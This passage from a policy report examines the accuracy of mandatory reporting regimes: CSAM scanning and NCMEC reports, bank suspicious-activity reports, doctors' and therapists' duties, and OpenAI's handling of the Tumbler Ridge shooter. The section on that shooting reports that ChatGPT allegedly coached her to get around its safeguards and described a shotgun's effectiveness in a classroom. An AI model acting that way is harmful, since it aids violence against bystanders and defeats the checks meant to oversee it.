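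Police can be wrong about content too. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, and admitted the mistake only after the journalist asked about it. An audit that treats every police decision as correct would include errors like this one.

Defenders of scanning also misuse numbers. The Commission concludes that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags, and that some tools have an error rate as low as 1 in 50 billion. The first claim fits Google's hash matching, but Yubo's moderators took no action on about one flag in eight. The second figure is PhotoDNA's design goal from 2008. Neither claim is much help in estimating how many people a company has wrongly reported.

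### Why the number of reports fell

Worldwide totals are even less useful as a measure of errors. According to Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography group, the CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. It received 21.3 million in 2025. More cautious scanning does not account for the whole 43% fall in 2024, and NCMEC has warned against reading the fall as a decline in abuse.

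NCMEC attributes part of the fall to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped detecting abuse material. The Commission's figures for the EU support this.

| Reports concerning the EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From chat, messaging and email services | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| From social media and online games | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 |
| All reports | 1,503,400 | 1,343,900 | 950,800 |

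Between 2023 and 2024, reports from messaging services fell by 487,500, more than the total fall of 393,000, while reports from social media and games continued to rise. A company that encrypts messages reports fewer false positives, but only because it also finds fewer real cases.

Some of the worldwide fall in reports may also come from how companies group them. If a thousand people share the same viral picture, a company can file a thousand reports or combine them into one. Grouping lowers the total without changing anything that users or scanners did. It can make a large difference because much of the material is repeated. According to NCMEC, fewer than half of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

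The apparent recovery in 2025 came mostly from Amazon's AI unit, which filed 1.1 million reports that year and later retracted nearly all of them. Without those reports, the total would have been about 20.2 million, slightly below the year before. The trend differs by country. Reports about Austria, for example, rose 19% in 2025, to 21,830, according to a government reply published by the Austrian Parliament.

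The mix of reports also changed while the total stayed roughly flat. Reports of online enticement, which hash matching can rarely check, rose by 158% to 1.4 million in 2025, after the REPORT Act made them compulsory. Their error rate is probably higher than that of reports about known images. That year, NCMEC labeled 4.5 million reports "informational" and 18.8 million as referrals. (These add up to more than the total of 21.3 million, probably because one report can go to several countries.) An informational report may still concern a real abuse image that has gone viral, so the informational share is not an error rate either.

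A few companies' decisions can change the number of reports more than any law does. When one large platform stopped scanning in 2020, reports about the EU fell by more than half. Before the exemption lapsed in April 2026, the German federal police warned that reports would fall drastically. But the big platforms kept scanning, and by June the police had seen only a slight decline, which was within the usual fluctuations and which they could not connect to the lapse.

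### What nobody could say about convictions

The Commission also had to consider whether the exemption was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits to children justified the intrusion on everyone else. That required some idea of how many children the reports helped to find and how many abusers they helped to convict, which the Commission could not get from the governments' figures.

The 2024 figures include 22,473 identified children, but 19,344 of these were in Germany, whose statistics don't separate cases that began with a company's report from those that began with other sources. Austria, which counted only children found through NCMEC's reports, listed six. The conviction figures have similar problems. Ireland reported charges and summonses instead of convictions, and Finland's 3,621 for 2023 cover every sexual offense against children, online or not.

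Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their convictions all resulted from NCMEC's reports. Estonia had four convictions in 2024. Sweden had 14, down from 95 in 2023. A conviction may come years after the report, so dividing Sweden's 14 convictions by its 23,834 reports would not give a success rate. In 2023 the Swedish police ran a national operation to clear neglected reports dating back as far as 2018.

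The Commission concluded that it could not establish a clear link between convictions and reports, and that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality, but it added that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". Breyer calls this an argument from ignorance, and he is right, since the same would be true if nobody had collected any data. His own claim that the system produces "noise" for the police has the same weakness, because missing records do not show that scanning fails. The governments that traced their results found some children and some offenders.

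The Commission also argued that it is inappropriate to judge proportionality by the number of children rescued, given the harm abuse does to each child. This is a good argument against setting a minimum number of rescues, but not against counting them.

Governments still struggle to answer basic questions about outcomes. In September 2026, the far-right AfD submitted parliamentary questions asking how many of Germany's 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*). The Austrian Ministry of Justice, when asked, had no data on how many of the 2025 convictions resulting from such reports concerned sharing pictures or abuse within a family.

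### What a service should publish

A measurement standard should let an outsider work out how often each tool is wrong, how much it misses and how many innocent people it affects. Most of these can be measured with few resources.

Measuring the error rate first requires a random sample of flags from each tool, judged by someone outside the company who doesn't know what the company decided. The sample should include removals that nobody appealed and reports that nobody reviewed. If 20 of 1,000 sampled flags are wrong, the sample's error rate is 2%, and the true rate very likely lies between 1% and 3%. If none are wrong, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Reviewing 1,000 flags at half a minute each takes a little over eight hours. The outside reviewer must be allowed to look at CSAM, which limits the role to the police and organizations such as NCMEC or, if the EU passes its permanent law,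 perhaps the EU Centre.

Companies should report each tool's error rate separately, because a combined rate can hide a small, inaccurate tool behind a large, accurate one. Suppose hash matching produces 10,000 flags, of which 0.5% are wrong, and a classifier produces 500, of which 20% are wrong. The combined error rate is only 1.4%, even though the classifier causes two thirds of the mistakes.

The error rate should be measured per account as well as per item. Suppose a system flags 99 illegal pictures from each of ten abusers and one lawful picture from each of ten parents. Only 1% of the flagged pictures are mistakes, but half of the flagged people are innocent.

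Missed cases are harder to measure. On public posts, an auditor can review a random sample of what the software did not flag. In private mail, this would mean opening an enormous number of innocent people's pictures. If reviewers opened three million unflagged pictures and found no CSAM, they could be 95% sure that fewer than one in a million unflagged pictures were CSAM. In the traffic Microsoft scanned in 2024, one in a million would be 9,600 pictures, compared with the 26,000 it found.

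Three methods would intrude on fewer people. An auditor could sample only items that scored just below a classifier's threshold. If 10,000 items fall in that band and five of a random 500 are violations, the software is missing about 100 violations in the band. For hash matching, an organization that lawfully holds abuse images could crop and compress some of them and count how many the live system still recognizes. User reports allow a rough check without extra searching. If users report 200 real cases and the classifier had already flagged 120 of them, its recall is about 60%. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to report blatant cases, which are also the easiest for software to find.

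Alongside these results, the company should publish the threshold it used and the number of items it scanned, which Google, Meta and Yubo did not give the Commission. It may be better to give the exact threshold only to the auditor, since an abuser could use it to avoid detection.

Finally, the police should record what became of each report, in categories that keep the different kinds of failure apart:

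- The content was lawful everywhere.
- The content was lawful in the country that received the report.
- The content was illegal, but the account holder was not responsible.
- The content was illegal, but the police could not identify a suspect.
- The police merged the report with another case.
- The police opened an investigation, with its eventual result.
- Nobody has examined the report yet.

The last category matters because a backlog like Sweden's would otherwise look like false reports. NCMEC could add a field for the outcome to the case management tool it already runs, which police forces in the United States and abroad use to receive, sort and pass on reports.

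Companies would need to see some of these outcomes, at least after disclosure could no longer harm an investigation. They could then identify which hashes and classifier scores keep producing mistakes, and they would have a reason to reopen an account like that of the San Francisco father whom the police cleared.

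## What earlier reporting duties did to false reports

Older reporting duties give some indirect evidence of how many innocent people get reported under such a duty, which published CSAM figures do not show. American banks must report suspicious customers, American doctors must report suspected child abuse, and therapists in many states must act when a patient threatens someone. Since 2018, Germany has been able to fine large platforms that leave illegal posts online.

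### Suspicious activity reports

American banks file two main kinds of report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. They file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. Criminals got around this rule by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which depends on the bank's judgment. According to FinCEN (2025), a bank must file a SAR on activity worth at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that, for example, a customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. Federal law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the SAR and protects the bank from lawsuits over it.

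In Britain a report can also freeze the customer's money. A bank that suspects it is handling criminal funds can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make a payment, and that consent protects its staff from prosecution for money laundering. The agency has seven working days to answer, and until then the bank can't safely move the money. Affected businesses can't learn why their payments are on hold, according to Police Professional's *Criminals "slipping through the net" due to low-quality money laundering reports*.

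The Law Commission's *Money Laundering*, which summarizes an official review of these rules, describes a barrister who lost access to his personal and business accounts one Christmas and had £20 in cash. A friend paid the court fees for an urgent injunction. Unlike the fathers whom Google reported, the barrister found a court that would intervene, and he regained access. But the bank promptly gave notice that it was closing his accounts, and he had great difficulty opening new ones elsewhere.

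The Commission also examined a sample of 536 British requests for consent, a kind of check that almost nobody has done on CSAM reports. To meet the legal test for suspicion, the person reporting need only think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the money is criminal. About 15% of the requests failed even this low test, and only 52.4% gave any objective ground for suspicion. If the sample was typical, reporters sent about 4,100 unnecessary requests in 18 months. The audit can't show how many of the customers were innocent, because it assessed the reasons that reporters gave, and a badly written report may still concern a real criminal.

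Bank staff in Britain can be prosecuted for failing to report, and the Law Commission (2019) heard evidence that this encourages defensive reporting. Conflicting guidance made the problem worse. The Commission found that accountants' guidance warned against speculative reports, while lawyers' guidance said that a suspicion need not rest firmly on specific facts.

### How much of it the police use

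American financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The share that helps the police depends heavily on what counts as help.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| New tax-crime investigations whose main suspect had a bank report on file, 2025 | 88.6% |
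| New tax-crime investigations that began with a bank report, 2025 | 11.7% |
| SARs that prompted police to contact the bank, 2017 (median of the banks that kept count) | 4% |

The first two figures come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the difference between them suggests that investigators mostly use the reports to learn more about people they already suspect. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that police could get such information with a warrant. His headline comparison is unfair because the 275 is an estimate of the IRS investigations that began with a SAR, while most of the 28.7 million reports are automatic ones about cash. Counting only SARs gives about one new investigation for every 17,500 SARs. That ratio still leaves out investigations by other agencies, 464 of which can search the database.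 The FBI's figures for five of its programs link its suspects to about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or 0.4%.

The 4% comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs, dismissing roughly 24 alerts for each one they reported. The 4% probably understates how often police use SARs, because officers can search the database without calling the bank. An unused report also isn't necessarily false, since the police may lack the time to pursue a real launderer.

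Banks have little chance to learn which of their reports are useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that even FinCEN gets limited data on how the police use the reports (ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog*, 2022). British banks told the Law Commission that they wanted more feedback on which reports were useful.

### The "crying wolf" model

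A standard argument for heavy fines is that they make companies more careful. The economist Előd Takáts showed how they can instead leave the authorities less well informed. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, named the problem after the boy whose false alarms taught the village to ignore him. His model has five steps:

1. A payment arrives that has a small chance of being money laundering.
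2. The bank can pay to examine it. If it does, it gets a clue, either "suspicious" or "not suspicious", that is right more often than not.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report can't convey how strong the clue was.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

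A bank that has examined a payment reports it when

(chance of laundering) × (chance that the government discovers it) × (fine) > cost of reporting

The cost rule applies here too, with a mistaken report costing only the price of filing it. An invented example shows what happens as the fine rises. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are laundering, and the bank's clue is right 90% of the time. Examining a payment costs $1 and reporting it costs $50. One in ten unreported cases comes to light, and investigators have time to check 540 payments.

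| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share that concern laundering | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $7,100 | Examines and reports nothing | 0 | | about 5 |
| About $7,100 to $446,000 | Reports the suspicious payments | 1,080 | 8.3% | 45 |
| Above $446,000 | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | about 5 |

With a moderate fine, the investigators check half of the 1,080 reports and find half of the 90 launderers among them. With a very high fine, even a payment that looks innocent is worth reporting, because its chance of being laundering (about one in 900) makes the expected fine larger than the $50 cost of a report. The investigators then have a report on every payment and can't tell from the reports which payments to check first. They catch as many launderers as they would with no reports, but the bank has spent $510,000 on reporting. In Takáts's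 model, the government chooses how much to investigate instead of making a fixed number of checks, and prosecutions still rise with the fine at first and then fall back to where they began.

Two of his conclusions are counterintuitive. The first is that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate harmful crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to get caught, which already pushes it to report. In the example, if the government discovered one unreported case in five instead of one in ten, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $223,000. A legislature that responds to a terrible crime with both more police and higher fines can easily give banks too strong an incentive to report.

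Second, if reporting is too cheap, there may be no fine that produces useful reports. Suppose that software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to ten cents. The bank will now report everything if the fine exceeds $892, but it won't spend $1 examining each payment unless the fine is at least about $1,120. Any fine high enough to make the bank examine payments will therefore also make it report all of them. Takáts proposed charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would consider how each extra report makes all the others less useful. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

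### Whether banks really cried wolf

Takáts tested the model against American records. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual growth in banks' SARs more than doubled, from about 20,000 in the years before 2001 to about 45,000 after, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were learning to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". One mistaken report named Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

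This fits the model but is weak support for it. The evidence covers one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Nobody can measure laundering directly, so Takáts had to rely on rough estimates that its volume had stayed constant. FinCEN's complaint is more persuasive because it describes banks' motives, though FinCEN could observe their filings but not their reasoning.

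Studies of Italy used better data and disagree with each other. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at banks that authorities had inspected with changes at other banks over the same period. This removes trends that affect all banks alike, so it gives much stronger evidence of cause than a national chart. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

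By contrast, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, concluded that Italian bankers probably did over-report between 2009 and 2012, after Italy replaced fixed criteria with banks' own assessment of risk. They found signs that false reports had increased, and inferred from a theoretical model that missed cases had fallen. They also assumed that the Italian agency receiving the reports never misjudged one, which is doubtful because the agency had a backlog.

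The two results can be reconciled. In Takáts's model, stronger pressure improves reporting until the fine gets too high, and Italian banks may have been below that point. Inspections also differ from fines for failing to report, because an inspector can look at a bank's whole system and criticize useless reports as well as missing ones, while such a fine punishes only the missing ones. dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also cite research finding that over-reporting fell and quality improved in the Netherlands, while the opposite happened in the United States.

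### Washington's retreat

American regulators have recently tried to make it safer for banks not to file a SAR. In joint guidance on 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators said that a bank does not have to write down why it decided against filing. FinCEN had encouraged such notes since 2006, and a Treasury official acknowledged that banks felt obliged to keep "an increasingly onerous level of documentation", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. An employee who had to justify not filing in writing, and could expect an examiner to read the justification, had a reason to file a doubtful report instead.

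The guidance also says that cash transactions near $10,000 are not suspicious in themselves, and that a bank need not review a customer again just because it has already filed a SAR on them. The second point makes it less likely that one weak suspicion will produce a new report every few months.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change. Once a bank had properly set up its compliance program, regulators could bring certain enforcement actions only over the most serious deficiencies in running it (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks can't detect and report everything (JD Supra, *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). The proposal is close to the "safe harbor" that Takáts suggested in 2006, a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record. Regulators would punish a bad system instead of a single missed case, so a bank would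 have less reason to report a payment it had examined and honestly thought innocent.

The argument for caution about lighter enforcement is that fines punished real failures. In the year to September 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties, including one against TD Bank. Lighter enforcement could reduce false reports but also let more money laundering through, and it is too early for data on either effect.

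A simpler reform would raise the dollar thresholds. According to GAO, FinCEN estimated that doubling them would have cut SARs by 21% and currency reports by 65% in 2018. SARs would have fallen much less because suspicious activity often involves larger sums or continues until it reaches them. Online services can't use this remedy because CSAM has no equivalent of a small, unimportant payment.

### Doctors and "reasonable suspicion"

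American doctors must report suspected child abuse, usually when they have a "reasonable suspicion". German law uses a similarly vague phrase, "gewichtige Anhaltspunkte" (weighty indications), but doesn't make reporting mandatory. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) used answers from 1,581 doctors in Germany to compare how sure pediatricians in the two countries needed to be before they would consider a report. They concluded that inconsistencies within individual doctors' judgments influenced reporting more than legislation did.

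If that is right, a legal duty is less precise than lawmakers assume, because it requires people to act at a threshold that they don't apply consistently. The survey can't prove this, because the two countries differ in more than their reporting laws, and what doctors write on a questionnaire may not match what they do when facing a frightened family.

*Reasonable suspicion in reporting child maltreatment*, an earlier survey by Berthold, Jud and colleagues (2021), starts from the premise that vague legal wording leads professionals to interpret the reporting threshold very differently. If one doctor reports at a 10% chance of abuse and another at 50%, then whether a child with a bruise that suggests a 30% chance is reported depends on which doctor is on duty. The survey also notes that health services miss most cases of maltreatment, so vague wording can produce false negatives in one clinic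 as well as false positives in another.

The mistakes don't fall evenly on families either. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of children treated for fractures. Doctors were eight times more likely to order a full set of skeletal X-rays for Black and Latinx children than for White children, and four times more likely to report them. The difference remained regardless of the family's insurance status or the likelihood that abuse had caused the injury. In another study, of children in intensive care with head injuries, the gap was widest among those with a low estimated risk of abuse. The doctors applied a looser standard to some families, and ordering more X-rays also gave them more chances of finding something doubtful. Google's reviewers similarly increased their chances of a doubtful finding when they searched a reported father's whole archive.

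Software could reduce some of this variation because it applies the same threshold to every picture. Some would remain, because each company sets its own threshold and interprets "apparent violation" for itself, and a classifier trained on reviewers' past decisions can learn their prejudices.

### Therapists and the duty to warn

In 1969 a student at the University of California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he intended to. Her parents sued the university. California's highest court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger, and in 1976 it widened this to a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that, depending on the facts, a therapist might meet the wider duty by warning the victim, hospitalizing the patient or notifying the authorities.

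*Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* argues that a warning alone always satisfies a therapist's duty, even where hospital treatment might protect the victim better. It also argues that a therapist who has given a warning may have a defense against a lawsuit for failing to hospitalize the patient. An almost empty CSAM report protects a company in much the same way.

Critics of the ruling feared that dangerous patients would avoid therapy or hide their thoughts if their therapist might report them. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this with homicide rates. States adopted their rules at different times, and some required a warning while others only permitted one. He used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between states. He found that mandatory duties increased homicides.

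That result is alarming for a law meant to save lives, but there are good reasons for caution. Homicide in the United States rose and fell sharply in the decades when states were adopting these duties, and a state might have adopted one because violence was already rising. The comparison also depends on how researchers classify each state. In a separate review, Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while an earlier count found 27. The counts differ because court rulings can be hard to interpret. Homicide rates also don't include the reason for each killing, so the model can't identify those that happened because a patient stayed away from treatment.

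The duty also seems to generate few warnings. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*, which used San Francisco records, counted 337 notifications in the first five years after California's 1986 law took effect. For so few warnings to change a homicide rate, the law would have to work mainly by discouraging people who never appear in the count. That is possible, and Edwards's explanation requires it, but such an effect would be hard to confirm.

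The finding identifies a problem that no audit of reports could detect. If a reporting duty drives people away from places where someone might have noticed them, the remaining reports can all be accurate while more harm goes unseen. Online, for example, offenders can move to encrypted services.

### Germany's fines for illegal posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, required large platforms to run a complaints procedure and remove illegal posts quickly, in some cases within 24 hours. Platforms could face fines of up to €50 million for systemic failure. Critics expected platforms to delete anything doubtful, as providers did in Fiala and Husovec's maze experiment.

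Early evidence did not show mass removals under Germany's NetzDG. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* concluded that the law had not provoked mass takedown requests and that its effects fell between its supporters' hopes and its critics' fears. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* found that the law may have led platforms to remove hate speech faster, but that their first transparency reports contained too little information to be sure. A low number of requests is also a poor measure of over-removal, because a platform can delete posts under its own rules without anyone filing a complaint under the law.

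In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) compared groups of users before and after the law and found that far-right users' tweets about refugees became 4% less toxic. In a later version, they reported that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure (a measure of how widely exposure varied). People also used the moderated platforms more, which doesn't suggest that they felt silenced.

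These are real benefits, and the design is good evidence that the law caused them, but it doesn't measure how many lawful posts disappeared. Toxicity would fall if platforms removed only illegal abuse, if they removed every angry post about refugees, or if users chose their words more carefully.

The best-known evidence of over-removal comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that examined deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Its article in Tech Policy Press, *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, reports that the great majority of the deleted comments were legal. But a legal comment can still break a platform's rules. The pattern also appeared in France and Sweden, where Germany's NetzDG law doesn't apply, so the study is weak evidence that the law caused it. Researchers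 would need to know what share of deleted comments were legal before 2018.

### Which conditions carry over to automated detection

In these studies, more pressure usually produced more reports or faster removals, but the extra reports were worse only in some cases. Some of the better results came where the authority did something other than punish individual omissions. Italy sent inspectors, and Germany reserved its fines for systemic failure. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, so it should guide a new law but not settle its design.

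American CSAM reporting shares three features with the banking system that Takáts described. The law punishes failure to report, it protects most mistaken reports, and companies rarely learn which reports helped. But reporting is more expensive for banks. The banks in the 2017 survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or $3,750 for each SAR, although that money also paid for other work. Filling in one form could take an employee three hours when Takáts was writing. Amazon filed over a million CSAM reports without anyone opening the files. If banks report too much when each report is expensive, a service whose reports cost almost nothing has even less reason to hold back. Banks may soon have less reason to hold back too, since Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase SAR filings dramatically.

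Takáts's result holds because a bank can't say in a short report how suspicious it was, and nobody can reconstruct later what it knew. Software can remove both limits. A service can attach the classifier's score to a report, state whether an employee opened the file, and keep a log for a regulator to inspect. In the earlier example, investigators who received 10,000 reports with the clues attached could start with the 1,080 suspicious ones and would again catch 45 launderers.

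This would solve the police's problem, but the other 8,920 customers would still have a report in a government database, and all but ten of them would be innocent. A score helps the innocent customers only if the law also lets the service withhold low-scoring reports or lets the recipient delete them.

A fee for each report would work badly for American online services. Banks must monitor their customers, so a fee can discourage weak reports without letting a bank stop monitoring. Online services may stop whenever they like. The fine for failing to report already gives them a reason to stop, and a fee would add another. The banking model predicts that a heavier penalty could bring a flood of reports, but online services could also respond by no longer monitoring and sending none.

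## When an AI chat service should tell the police

AI chat services, like other American online services, already report CSAM to NCMEC. But when a user tells a chatbot they want to kill people, federal law generally leaves the company to decide whether to tell the police. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 made that discretion a political issue.

### CSAM reports from AI companies

A chat service can come across CSAM when a user uploads an abuse image or asks the software to generate one. OpenAI reports both uploads and requests, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Hash matching can identify a known image in an upload. A request is only text, so a classifier or a person has to judge what the user wanted, and either could mistake a scene from a novel or a survivor's account of her own childhood for a request. The legal duty to report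 is also less clear if the software refuses, because no image exists. Section 2258A permits a company to report an offense that a user may be planning, but does not require it.

OpenAI's reports have multiplied since 2024. The 2026 figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and the earlier ones from Briefly.

| First half of | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
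|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold in 2025, but the number of items in them rose 23-fold, because the company went from filing one report for every three or four items to filing about one for each. OpenAI also counts follow-up reports, and may file several about the same user or the same picture. The 69% rise in 2026 is harder to explain by a change in filing, since reports and items grew at the same rate. More users, a wider search or a lower threshold could each have caused it. The totals don't show how many reports were right, and Amazon's AI unit filed more than a million in 2025 that were nearly all wrong.

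Other reporting laws for AI companies cover the companies' models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report serious safety incidents involving their own models, but neither requires them to report dangerous customers. Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, describes such state laws as transparency measures for the most advanced, or "frontier," models.

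### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", after its software flagged the account and people reviewed it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. She had reportedly described scenarios involving gun violence.

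OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police at the time but decided the account did not meet its threshold for doing so. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed the closed account on 20 February. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, then called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). The justice minister threatened legislation.

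OpenAI gave two reasons for not telling the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon on 26 February that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research group at McGill University, reports that OpenAI had also worried about "over-enforcement", such as the harm to a young person if police turned up unannounced.

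O'Leary promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Her letter suggests that a more important change came before the shooting. Over the previous several months, OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts on its referral criteria and had made the criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would now refer the account it had closed in June 2025.

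If OpenAI had adopted those criteria by January, it could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. The letter does not mention such a review. A company that lowers its reporting threshold normally catches only future cases unless someone also reviews old ones.

Closing Van Rootselaar's account did not keep her off ChatGPT either. She opened a second one, which OpenAI found only when her name became public, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

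In September 2026 the American journalist Mark Follman published some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes its advice to "just be clever about it". The Canadian Press (September 2026) adds that the chatbot allegedly gave a vivid description of a shotgun's effectiveness in a classroom. If these accounts are right, a report to the police would have addressed only part of the problem, because the chatbot was also giving her advice. A user who learns to phrase things carefully also gives reviewers less to notice.

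### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 21 September. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province's central allegation about police notification is that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to report conversations staff had flagged as dangerous. No court has ruled on the allegation.

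The allegation suggests a different failure from the one O'Leary described. Better wording could fix a threshold that was too high. But if OpenAI's staff thought the account had crossed the threshold and their managers overruled them, rewording it would change little, and any future law would have to address who decides.

Outsiders have little evidence to tell these failures apart. OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The Canadian Press (October 2026) reports that the company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting.

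The case resembles *Tarasoff*, but a chat service can choose how much it reads, whereas a therapist can hardly avoid hearing what a patient says. British Columbia can point to an internal recommendation only because OpenAI scanned the conversations and had people review them. A service that did neither would have no such record. If the province wins on this allegation alone, other companies' lawyers may conclude that reading flagged chats is legally risky, much as the CSAM statute's actual-knowledge rule can give a service a reason not to search.

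### What OpenAI's standard covers

OpenAI has described its procedure in several places, and together they give these steps:

1. Software flags a conversation that may involve plans to harm other people.
2. A small team trained on the company's usage policies reviews it and can close the account.
3. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Few cases get this far.
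4. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The wording of the last step comes from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. An August 2025 version, quoted by Al-Sibai in the magazine Futurism, was narrower and less definite. It covered "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI said it "may refer" such a case.

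A threat is credible if the user means it, and imminent if the harm might come soon. The imminence test works badly for planned attacks. The shooting happened eight months after OpenAI closed the account in June 2025, so on any ordinary reading it was not imminent at that time. A strict imminence test excludes the warnings that would give the police the most time to act.

OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in its standard but says it would now refer the same account to the police. Either its reviewers now count a risk as imminent even when the conversation gives no date, or the word no longer limits them much. Users therefore can't predict from the published standard what OpenAI would report, and neither can legislators who want to copy it into law.

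The standard covers only danger to others. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. That policy is defensible because a police visit can make a suicidal person's situation worse, but it is harder to apply to someone who, like Van Rootselaar, kills other people and then herself.

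Police can also approach the company. OpenAI (2026) says it will give a government agency user data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It reports receiving 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but its transparency page gives no count of the cases it took to the police itself. The public can see the exact number of CSAM reports, which the law requires OpenAI to make, but not the number of threats of violence it refers to the police under its own rule.

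### Whether a legal duty would prevent attacks

Tumbler Ridge is the best evidence for a duty to report. People at OpenAI looked at the account, applied a private rule that the company now rejects, and had eight months in which a warning could have helped. The company's rejection of the rule is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because O'Leary wrote her letter knowing the outcome and facing a threat of legislation. It is also unclear what the police would have done in June 2025 with a report about violent scenarios that might have included no target or date.

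The main argument against a duty to report is that attackers are very rare among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 100 of them reveal a real plan for a serious attack in a given year, and its software and reviewers catch 90. In this invented example, the share of reports that are correct depends heavily on how often the service wrongly flags other users.

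| Innocent users whom the service refers | Mistaken referrals a year | Share of referrals that concern a real plan |
|---|---|---|
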